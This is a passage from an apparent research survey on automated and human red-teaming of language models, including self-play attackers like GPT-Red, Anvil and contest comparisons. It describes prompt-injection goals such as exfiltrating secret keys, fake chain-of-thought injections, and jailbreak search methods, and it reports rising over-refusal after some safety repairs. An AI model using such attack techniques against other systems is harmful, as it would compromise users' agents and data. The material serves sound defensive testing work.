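The repair starts with the reward model, which learns to prefer the safe replies in the cases it got wrong. The target then trains on the repaired reward model's scores. If the target trained first, it would learn from a reward that still contained the mistakes.

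Liang and colleagues measured the share of completely safe replies from the target, Qwen3-1.7B. On HarmBench, the full repair raised that share from 75% to 95%. Repairing only the target, with 3,000 successful attacks, raised it to 86%. The full repair, which also fixes the reward model, reached 91% with only 2,000 examples, so that fix seems to have mattered more than collecting extra attacks.

Wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 7% to 10%, and to 19% without the training examples meant to prevent over-refusal. Leaving out these examples also raised the safety score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, from 97% to 99%, so a developer who looked only at safety would have chosen the version that wrongly refused more often.

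When the researchers ran the attacker again after the repair, the share of its attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The second round drew on the same kinds of topic, persona, goal and tactic as the first, so it is weak evidence of how well the repair works against other attacks. ARES covers only single messages of ordinary text, and Liang and colleagues note that it isn't designed to stop attacks that append optimised strings of characters.

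### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is the largest known use of self-play for safety. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The defenders were a varied group of models, including GPT-5.5 and earlier ones.

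Most of the training scenarios come from ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing, coding or reading email. Each has a *threat model*, which states what the attacker controls and what counts as success. GPT-Red might control the body of one email, a banner on a web page or part of a local file, but it can't change the user's own instruction files. One round works as follows.

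1. The system picks a task, a defender, the place where the attack will go and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red sees limited information about the task, usually including the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it as often as its budget allows. It then submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
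4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the threat model.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In the prompt injection tasks, a defender that stops working as soon as it sees anything suspicious resists the attack but doesn't finish the task, so neither it nor GPT-Red fully succeeds. The game is therefore usually not zero-sum, and Self-RedTeam's theorem doesn't apply. But the reward directly discourages blanket refusal, without a separate set of benign requests.

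A program can't check whether a jailbreak succeeded, so the system uses a rubric to score how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The system rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the reply would give the user no new information.

The trial runs in step 3 give GPT-Red more information than many real attackers would have. It sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did in response to a draft, along with the probabilities the defender assigned to the words in its own output. This information helps GPT-Red find weaknesses for OpenAI to fix, but its success rates don't measure how often an outsider would succeed.

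Having many defenders was important because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers later trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

### Whether training goes round in circles

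Self-play can cycle, as rock-paper-scissors would if each player always chose the move that beat the opponent's last one. An attacker might switch from trick A to trick B once the defender learns to block A. If the defender loses the ability to block A while learning to block B, the attacker can switch back, and both models keep changing without getting better.

The attack success rate during training can't rule out cycling. In a smaller self-play experiment, Wallace and colleagues saw the rate fall each time the defender blocked a strategy and rise again when the attacker found another, but cycling would produce the same rise and fall.

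A better test is to save copies of both models throughout training and play attackers from one stage against defenders from another. If the attacker were cycling, later versions would often lose to defenders that earlier versions had beaten. Wallace and colleagues found that later attackers did better against almost every saved defender. The defender's resistance to attacks outside its training also rose fairly steadily, so it didn't seem to be forgetting what it had learned. This is good evidence against cycling in that experiment, which used a smaller defender and tasks where lower-priority messages are meant to override higher-priority instructions. The full GPT-Red run could still have cycled, though including older models among the defenders should make that less likely, since the attacker loses reward if it forgets how to beat them.

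In the same experiment, defenders improved faster and ended up more robust when the attacker trained alongside them than when the attacker was frozen, even if the frozen attacker could try out its attacks and revise them.

### The effect on GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. Direct prompt injections come in the user's own message. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of these attacks. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time.

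Training also made the target more resistant to "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. In these attacks, the planted text imitates the target's private reasoning, and the target continues from it as if the reasoning were its own. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Successive models differ in more than their training against GPT-Red's attacks, so these comparisons don't isolate its contribution. Precursors of GPT-Red also helped train some of the intermediate models. The smaller experiment is better evidence that self-play itself makes defenders more robust. The GPT-5.6 results show that a production model can become very resistant to this attacker.

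Indirect injections remain a bigger problem than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives their average success rates from OpenAI's August update as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct injections. These are the success rates of attempts in test environments, so they don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use.

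Wallace and colleagues say they tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and designed tasks to detect unnecessary refusals. They report that normal capabilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures for the refusal tests. The result is plausible because the model was rewarded for finishing the task. However, the smaller studies found that compliance with benign requests could fall by several percentage points even when the reward discouraged refusal, so the refusal figures would be useful.

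### Robustness to other attackers

A defender may learn to resist only the attacks it trained on. To test for this, Wallace and colleagues ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and every agentic coding task. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of attacks in the easiest of these tests and just over 50% in the hardest, so its resistance clearly extended beyond the attacks it trained on. But GPT-Red wrote both the training and test attacks, so the results don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against a different attacker.

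With one grading error corrected, GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that human red-teamers wrote for a 2025 competition. But they wrote the attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

An attacker trained against the new model is a harder test. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so it could try prompts on the new model but hadn't trained against it. In *Climbing the Hill*, the best attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Luna broke 87.5% of test cases within ten attempts. At the 2.94% success rate from OpenAI's indirect tests, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 26% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but GPT-Red's low success rate doesn't mean that a newly trained attacker will fail.

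The improvement hasn't carried over clearly to jailbreaks either. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and less on attacks that span several messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the versions of Sol and Luna released in August, tested both models with jailbreaks that adapt and escalate over a conversation. They performed about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI describes these results as provisional, and the test left out the additional safeguards that protect its products. Sol scored 100% on known prompt injections hidden in connected apps, but GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored 100% on the same test, so it couldn't show any progress.

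## Trained attackers compared with human red-teamers

Developers would like to replace human red-teamers with trained attackers because people work slowly and must be paid for every attack. Comparisons published since 2025 disagree on whether automated attacks find as much, with results ranging from worse than people to moderately better to far better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

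### Crowdworkers in 2022

Anthropic's 2022 study shows in detail what human red-teaming involved before trained attackers became common. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation with an AI assistant, usually one to four turns long. The researchers asked workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to keep to one topic. Workers wrote down their plan before they started. Afterwards they rated their success from 0 to 4, and they reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

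Reviewers often disagreed with the workers' ratings. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement among them and the original worker had a kappa of only 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the original worker raised it to 0.55. The choice of judge also changed the findings. According to a preference model's scores, chatbots trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

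Some of the workers' attacks were as repetitive as those of a collapsed attacker model. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working quickly than by writing original attacks. Some reused one template, asking for an insult that began with a particular letter and targeted a particular group, and changed only the letter and the group. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks. Despite its size, the collection contained no attempts to get harmful computer code, and it lacked a type of role-play attack that Anthropic staff had found informally.

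### Scripts against manual attempts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared people who typed their attacks with people who wrote scripts to send them. The data came from Crucible, a free site where users try to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges where they automated at least some of their attempts, compared with 47.6% of those they tried only by hand.

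None of this automation involved a trained attacker. A typical script might send hundreds of variations on an idea its author already had. In one challenge, a script got past a chatbot guarding a hidden database table on its 614th attempt. In another, a person typing by hand got the secret in 12 attempts by asking for a riddle whose answer was the secret.

Automated attempts did better than manual ones on 25 of the 30 challenges. The table shows the five where manual attempts did better, followed by four where automated attempts had a large lead.

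| Challenge | Users | Share who automated | Solved by hand | Solved with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| whatistheflag3 | 222 | 6% | 51% | 50% |
| squeeze2 | 94 | 6% | 57% | 50% |
| librarian | 82 | 5% | 41% | 25% |
| squeeze3 | 83 | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| whatistheflag | 394 | 5% | 71% | 100% |
| spanglish | 113 | 4% | 37% | 80% |
| turtle | 87 | 5% | 8% | 75% |
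| popcorn | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |

Many of these differences are based on very few people. Only about four users automated librarian and about two automated squeeze3, so one more success would have changed the result. Mulla and colleagues suggest that scripts suit systematic searches and people suit problems that need creativity. The solving times don't fully fit this explanation, because manual solvers were faster on the systematic challenges.

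The overall gap is also partly due to persistence, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The researchers had to infer who was using a script, and they began by labelling sessions of more than 1,000 requests automated and those of ten or fewer manual. Someone who tried three prompts and lost interest therefore counted as a manual failure. People who write scripts are probably also more motivated and skilled. However, the scripts may have faced harder problems, because users had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve by hand in a few minutes.

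### Five hundred people against twelve defences

The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* gave people a much stronger reason to persist. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for first place and $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. They wrote prompt injections for agents doing AgentDojo's office tasks and could watch an agent's reasoning and actions as it ran.

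The October 2025 study also tested a search attack and an attacker trained with GRPO. The search attack uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts and keeps the most promising results, without changing the model's weights. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

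The human contestants and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a defence and a model. In each one, at least one contestant succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The claim that people still beat machines rests on this comparison, which did not include the trained attacker. The trained attacker was used against four other defences, which the contestants never faced. Its success rate was 98% against RPO, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model.

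The human red-teamers' lead also shrinks when they are judged individually. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search. The search attack ran only once on each scenario, while hundreds of people might attempt the same one, each starting afresh. The researchers expect that several independent runs would have helped the search considerably, since its results varied a lot from run to run.

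### GPT-Red's 84%

OpenAI's test of GPT-Red in July 2026 gave the opposite result. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Both attacked GPT-5.1, which was already an old model, in an internal copy of a public prompt injection contest. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios or goals.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

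OpenAI's announcement omits how many attempts each side made and whether the 13% comes from the original contestants. If it does, the human attackers had an unusually poor chance against GPT-5.1, because it joined the contest partway through and received fewer attempts than any other model. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) after 12,000 attempts, even though attacks on it had the lowest success rate per attempt of any model.

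Even so, unequal effort is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 84% and 13%. GPT-Red is probably the more productive attacker on this kind of task, but the announcement doesn't give enough information to say by how much.

### Why the results disagree

The three comparisons used different machines, and they also counted people differently.

| | Mulla and colleagues | *The Attacker Moves Second* | OpenAI's GPT-Red test |
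|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Users' own scripts | Search guided by a language model | Model trained by self-play |
| How people counted | Each user separately | All participants as one team | Not stated in the announcement |
| Attempts by people | 8.0 per session on average | Usually under 500 people per scenario, each with several tries | Not stated in the announcement |
| Attempts by the machine | 472.5 per session on average | Up to 800 per scenario | Not stated in the announcement |
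| Success, people | 47.6% | 100% | 13% |
| Success, machine | 69.5% | 69% | 84% |

A team's success rate can be much higher than its members' individual rates. If each of 100 people has an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will. A report could therefore truthfully put human success at 5% or at 99%. The average is a fair guide to what one more tester would add, but the best result matters more to a company worried about attacks from anyone on the internet, because a single person can publish a working attack.

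Success per attempt and success per scenario are also easy to confuse. When contestants in *The Attacker Moves Second* attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro behind a defence called MELON, at most 0.4% of their submissions worked. Against the same combination, the search attack broke 89% of scenarios within 800 queries. Because one figure is per submission and the other is per scenario, the gap is almost no evidence of which attacker is better.

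The number of attempts matters so much because small chances add up quickly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 in a row fail is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. An attacker who makes 300 attempts therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

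| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 55.1% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 63.4% | 95.1% | 99.97% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 99.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an average manual session of eight attempts on Crucible would succeed 7.7% of the time and an average automated session of 472 would succeed 99% of the time, even with equally good prompts. The actual gap was much smaller, which suggests that the attempts were far from independent. Sending 400 versions of a bad idea may be no more likely to succeed than sending one.

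Scenarios also vary in difficulty. If every attempt works in one scenario out of 100 and no attempt works in the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, but the attacker breaks only 1% of scenarios whether they make one attempt at each or 300. The contest results fall between this extreme and the formula's prediction. The 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 would average about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts that people would break about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 35%, because some scenarios were much harder than others and people didn't divide their effort evenly.

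More attempts also mean more false successes. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attacks, it has an 87% chance of passing at least one out of 100, so a person has to check the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* did this by hand for all its automated attacks.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same targets, goals and judge, and report how many scenarios each had broken after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. It would also compare equal numbers of people and independent runs of the attacker, such as fifty people with fifty runs, or one person with one run. A lone tester should ideally be skilled, since outperforming a weak one shows little.

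Even if human red-teamers and a trained attacker get the same number of attempts, the comparison is uneven, because a person takes minutes per attempt and a machine takes seconds. For a developer with a fixed budget, it is more useful to compare how many confirmed weaknesses each finds per dollar or per day. The trained attacker's total should then include the money and time spent on training, during which it may have made far more attempts than it makes in the test.

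A fair comparison also requires that both sides have the same information. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the trained attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defence, while the human contestants didn't know that there might be a defence. GPT-Red had already practised extensively at attacking other OpenAI models. Such advantages are reasonable when the aim is to find every weakness, but then the result doesn't measure inventiveness. The human contestants were also at a disadvantage because their scoring rewarded short prompts, so they spent some of their effort trimming attacks that already worked.

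No published comparison meets all these conditions. *The Attacker Moves Second* comes closest. In its most even comparison, one person and one run of an automated attack did almost equally well. However, the automated attack was a search attack from 2025, and both trained attackers and their targets have improved a great deal since then.

### New ideas and old tricks

Human red-teamers are often thought to be more original than automated attackers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) said automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that don't work. A year later, the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* used encodings, foreign languages, poems and fake system logs, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

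OpenAI's best counterexample is the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, which it presents as a new class of direct prompt injection discovered by an early version of GPT-Red. The idea may not have been entirely new, because people were already using the same basic trick in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. They planted imitation reasoning in thousands of submissions, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, at 4.3%. Those were indirect injections, so GPT-Red may well have found the direct version by itself.

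The contest also shows how much one inventive person can contribute. A single participant supplied 63 near-identical prompts that told the agent it was inside a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Such a trick is hard to find but easy to reuse, so a trained attacker could take over once a person has found it. Mulla and colleagues recommend this division of labour, with people supplying the ideas and programs trying the variations. Their own data don't quite support it, since users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of challenges and those who only automated solved 76.9%. However, the mixed group may have included many people who turned to scripts because they were stuck.

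### Realism and coverage

Trained attackers and human red-teamers both usually work under artificial conditions. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker would seldom see the user's whole conversation or know the names of the agent's tools, so attacks were easier in their contest than they would be in practice. The contest also ran without the filters that some companies place around their models.

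OpenAI has tried GPT-Red on one live system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It achieved all its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is better evidence of practical ability than a success in a simulated inbox, although an outsider might not get the system description and simulation that GPT-Red had.

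People are harder to replace when the test depends on knowing a place, a language or a profession. In its 2024 account, OpenAI says it chose outside testers for their scientific training, knowledge of regional politics or command of particular languages. A native speaker may recognise an insult or a political rumour that the attacker and judge would both miss. A trained attacker can write in many languages, but it learns only from failures that its judge can detect. The head-to-head tests above were not designed to measure this limitation.

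Human red-teamers can also leave gaps in coverage. The workers Ganguli and colleagues hired all lived in the United States, and of the 115 who answered a survey, about 82% were white and two-thirds had a degree. Many couldn't have judged the replies they were asking for. For example, someone who doesn't know chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work. OpenAI expects this problem to grow, because more capable models give answers that fewer people are qualified to check.

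### Cost and strain

Payments to human attackers can come to only a few dollars per successful attack. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attack and $4.40 per attack that the worker considered successful. Engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. Contests can cost even less per success in prize money. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute awarded $171,800 for a contest that produced 62,000 successful attacks, or $2.77 each. The later contest with 464 participants paid out about $4.63 per success. These contest figures leave out the cost of running the contest and the time of participants who won nothing.

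By contrast, a trained attacker costs a lot to train but very little per attack. If training costs $1 million and each successful attack then costs $4 less than a person's, the attacker pays for itself after 250,000 successes. That expense would be hard to justify for a single safety check, but reasonable for a company that wants huge numbers of attacks to train its next model, which is how OpenAI used GPT-Red. Smaller attackers cost far less, and the main ones in *Active Attacks* needed about a day of training.

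Red-teaming can also be unpleasant, because people have to read what the model writes. Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content, let them choose their own topics and encouraged them to take breaks. They let only a small group review other people's attacks, and paid them by the hour, at $20 or more, so that nobody had a quota to meet. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it.

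In 49 survey responses from 15 people, reviewers rated "upset" at 0.31 on average and "attentive" at 1.73, on a scale from 0 to 4. Some said they found the work fun. This is encouraging, but the group was small and had unusually good support, and the survey was optional. A trained attacker spares people from writing thousands of hateful or violent prompts, but they still have to read some of the replies to check the judge. Prompt injection tests should be easier on people, because a harmful action such as forwarding an email involves nothing disturbing to read.

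### What people are still paid to find

AI companies still pay people to find attacks, which suggests that trained attackers have not made human red-teamers redundant. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI were offering $300,000 in October 2026 for indirect prompt injections against AI agents. That was more than seven times the prize money of the late-2025 contest, which Gray Swan also ran.

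The targets were also closer to real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, says that contestants attacked "production agent harnesses". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory. An attack on one might start with hidden text on a scam website or an image posted to a forum, and it must still work after the harness has processed it and passed it to the model. Building such an attack takes far more technical skill than persuading a chatbot to break its rules.

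Gray Swan has its own automated attacker, Shade, but still relies on people. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, listed 19 public competitions as the source of the attacks it uses to test models. The competitions' sponsors may want new test material as much as they want to know whether people can outperform automated attackers, so the prize money is only indirect evidence that people find things those attackers miss.

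Capable human red-teamers are becoming harder to find, because fewer people now have both the skill and the inclination. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. He said the top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. The contest community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep them interested. The relaunched site has practice challenges for beginners and a route into professional testing for those who do well.

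## What the results show about a model's safety

Developers use red-teaming results to help decide whether a model is safe enough to release. When a trained attacker has rarely or never succeeded, the argument for release goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker made many attempts, and the judge counted few successes or none.
2. The judge missed few real successes.
3. Real attackers will do no better than this one did.
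4. The public will use the version that the attacker tested, with the same safeguards.
5. At this success rate, the harm from misuse will be tolerable.

Showing that a model has a weakness takes much less argument than showing that it is safe. One attack is enough, once someone has checked that it worked. If an attack fails, we learn only that this attacker found nothing with this budget and this judge.

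A different attacker may do much better. People spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block jailbreaks, and found only one fully successful attack. The British government's AI Security Institute later broke the filters with a fully automated method.

The tested version may also differ from the released one, and a newer version can be weaker in some respects. Anthropic based its case for its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to keep models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, partly on large-scale red-teaming of earlier classifiers, but it also tested release candidates.

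### What zero successes can prove

The formula for repeated attempts also shows what a run of failures can prove. Setting the chance that all n attempts fail to 5% gives the highest success rate per attempt, p, that is still plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 attempts produce no success, the success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But 0.1% may still be too high, because at that rate another 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

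The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 30 goals, and each goal is either easy or impossible for it. The test then gives only 30 independent observations, and up to 9.5% of similar goals could be easy. A judge that misses successful attempts also raises the limit. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 23.6% of successful attempts, which would raise a limit of 0.1% to about 0.13%.

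Most importantly, the limit applies only to prompts drawn from the attacker used in the test. It may not hold for an attacker that writes different prompts, as a 2026 study of three Anthropic models shows.

### Attacks by untrained models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. HackAgent, an open-source tool from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran four families of attack:

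- **TAP** writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and branches out from the rest.
- **PAIR** rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams.
- **PAP** rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority, without seeing the target's reply.
- **H4RM3L** applies fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates.

The attackers were open models with their refusals removed, and nobody trained them for these attacks. While an attack ran, a quick scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and a success counted only if at least four judges agreed.

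The table shows success rates before and after this review. The "before" figures follow from the share of flagged replies that the panel confirmed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, before | Opus 4.8, after | Fable 5, before | Fable 5, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 49% | 7.7% | 15.9% | 4.7% | not run | not run |
| TAP | 15.7% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
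| PAP | 5.4% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| H4RM3L | not reported | 0.17% | not reported | 0.04% | not run | not run |

Before the review, PAIR seemed to succeed about three times as often as TAP against Opus 4.8, but afterwards its success rate was slightly lower than TAP's. PAIR stops when the scorer marks a success, so its many rewrites probably gave it more chances to trigger a scoring error. The comparison is also uneven because PAIR covered only some of the requests. In both methods, one "attempt" is a whole search that can include dozens of prompts, so these rates are not the chance that a single prompt works.

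An upper limit calculated with the rule of three applies only to the attack that was tested. PAP succeeded on none of about 500 privacy requests to Fable 5, so the rule puts its success rate on such requests below about 0.6%. On the same requests, TAP succeeded 1.2% of the time and PAIR 2.4%.

The ranking of the models depended partly on how many panel votes were needed to count an attack as successful. With TAP and PAP combined, 2.7% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. If one or two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have ranked worst, but Fable 5 ranked best at every threshold.

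Fable 5 also returned blank replies more often. It gave a non-blank reply to 56.1% of the attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When only attempts that got a non-blank reply are counted, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. A blank reply prevents harm as effectively as a refusal, so the overall rates are the better measure of protection. However, Franco didn't test harmless requests, so the study can't show how much this protection reduces usefulness.

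These results also give a baseline for trained attackers. An untrained model using TAP succeeded on 5% to 9% of the requests, and about half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step. If a trained attacker found nothing on the same test, the most likely explanation would be that the attacker was weak. A trained attacker would have to beat the untrained methods with a similar budget to show that training helped.

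### Anvil

Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, Anvil, also relies mainly on search. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of matching all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal. It tested its system on eight questions about biological weapons against three generations of classifiers. The system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties that drew the human submissions ran for weeks or months. Anthropic chose the test in advance but judged the result itself.

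In Anvil, several copies of Claude attack the target in parallel, each changing its approach in response to the replies. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, and Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores. This description comes from *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's technical report by the Chinese technology site 智东西.

Anthropic compared Anvil with its previous best automated system on 124 cybersecurity tasks, using similar budgets. The older system broke 75 tasks and Anvil broke 118. Anyone judging safety by the older system's results would have counted 49 tasks as protected, even though Anvil could break at least 43 of them.

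Anthropic also uses Anvil to improve its safeguards. One classifier is meant to stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. To compare versions of it, researchers measure how many requests Anvil needs before half of its test sessions succeed. For Opus 5.5, the number rose from 2,631 with an early version to 9,003 with the current one, and for Fable 5.1 it rose from 1,254 to 3,764. Counting requests is useful when the attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, because the success rate would hardly differ between versions.

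To make these comparisons faster, the researchers built a set of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With this set, the evaluation took three hours instead of about a day, and the versions still ranked in the same order.

### When the same attacker trains and tests the model

When an attacker helps train a model and then tests it, a low success rate, such as GPT-Red's 0.05% against GPT-5.6, may show only that the model has learned to resist that attacker. The same problem could arise if Anthropic adjusted its classifiers to stop Anvil's attacks and then relied on Anvil to measure the improvement.

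A model's safety should be tested with a held-out attacker, one that played no part in the model's training. The attacker should also use a different method, since new prompts of a familiar kind are an easier test. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) gives a small example of testing with held-out questions. An AI agent was assigned to repair the safety of a Gemma model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its work repeatedly on 338 questions, while another 337 were not used until it had chosen its final version.

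On the held-out questions, the model was judged to have given harmful help in 1 of 663 gradings, down from 470. But it also refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 gradings, up from none. That increase of about seven percentage points exceeded the five-point limit that a version had to meet on the first set of questions to be eligible. Both sets came from the same two benchmarks, so the test couldn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

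Improvements on one test can carry over to others, but developers can't assume this without checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn conversations and on larger models.

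People can serve as held-out attackers too. Anthropic's researchers took samples of attacks by Anvil and by human testers, and Claude sorted them into 54 strategies. Both groups used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil missed a third of the strategies even though it beat the best human submission on nearly every question. The strategies that only people used were generally less effective, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used, but classifiers hardened against Anvil alone could remain vulnerable to some of them.

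Outside organisations can provide another check. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red-teamers found a range of weaknesses in the company's classifiers, both before and after release.

The strictest test is to train a new attacker against the finished model, as Yin and colleagues did with GPT-5.6. This takes more compute than replaying old attacks, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

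### Shared blind spots

The attacker, judge and target may all come from one family of models, with similar training data and safety training. The attacker may then rarely write the kind of prompt that the target handles badly, and the judge may miss the harmful responses that such prompts produce. Both errors make the target look safer than it is.

Suppose a certain kind of prompt always gets a harmful reply from the target. An independent attacker writes such a prompt in 1% of attempts, and an independent judge detects 90% of the harmful replies. In 3,000 attempts, the expected number of detected successes is about 27. If a related attacker writes such a prompt in only 0.01% of attempts and a related judge detects only 10% of the replies, the expected number is 0.03. The second test would almost certainly report no successes, although the target is equally weak in both.

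Using models from several companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since Jev and Llama Guard 3 made some of the same mistakes. In the HackAgent study, four of the five judges agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of flagged replies. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with them on only 53% to 59% and labeled far fewer replies harmful. Gemini may be too lenient, or the other four may be making the same mistake. People would have to read the replies to find out.

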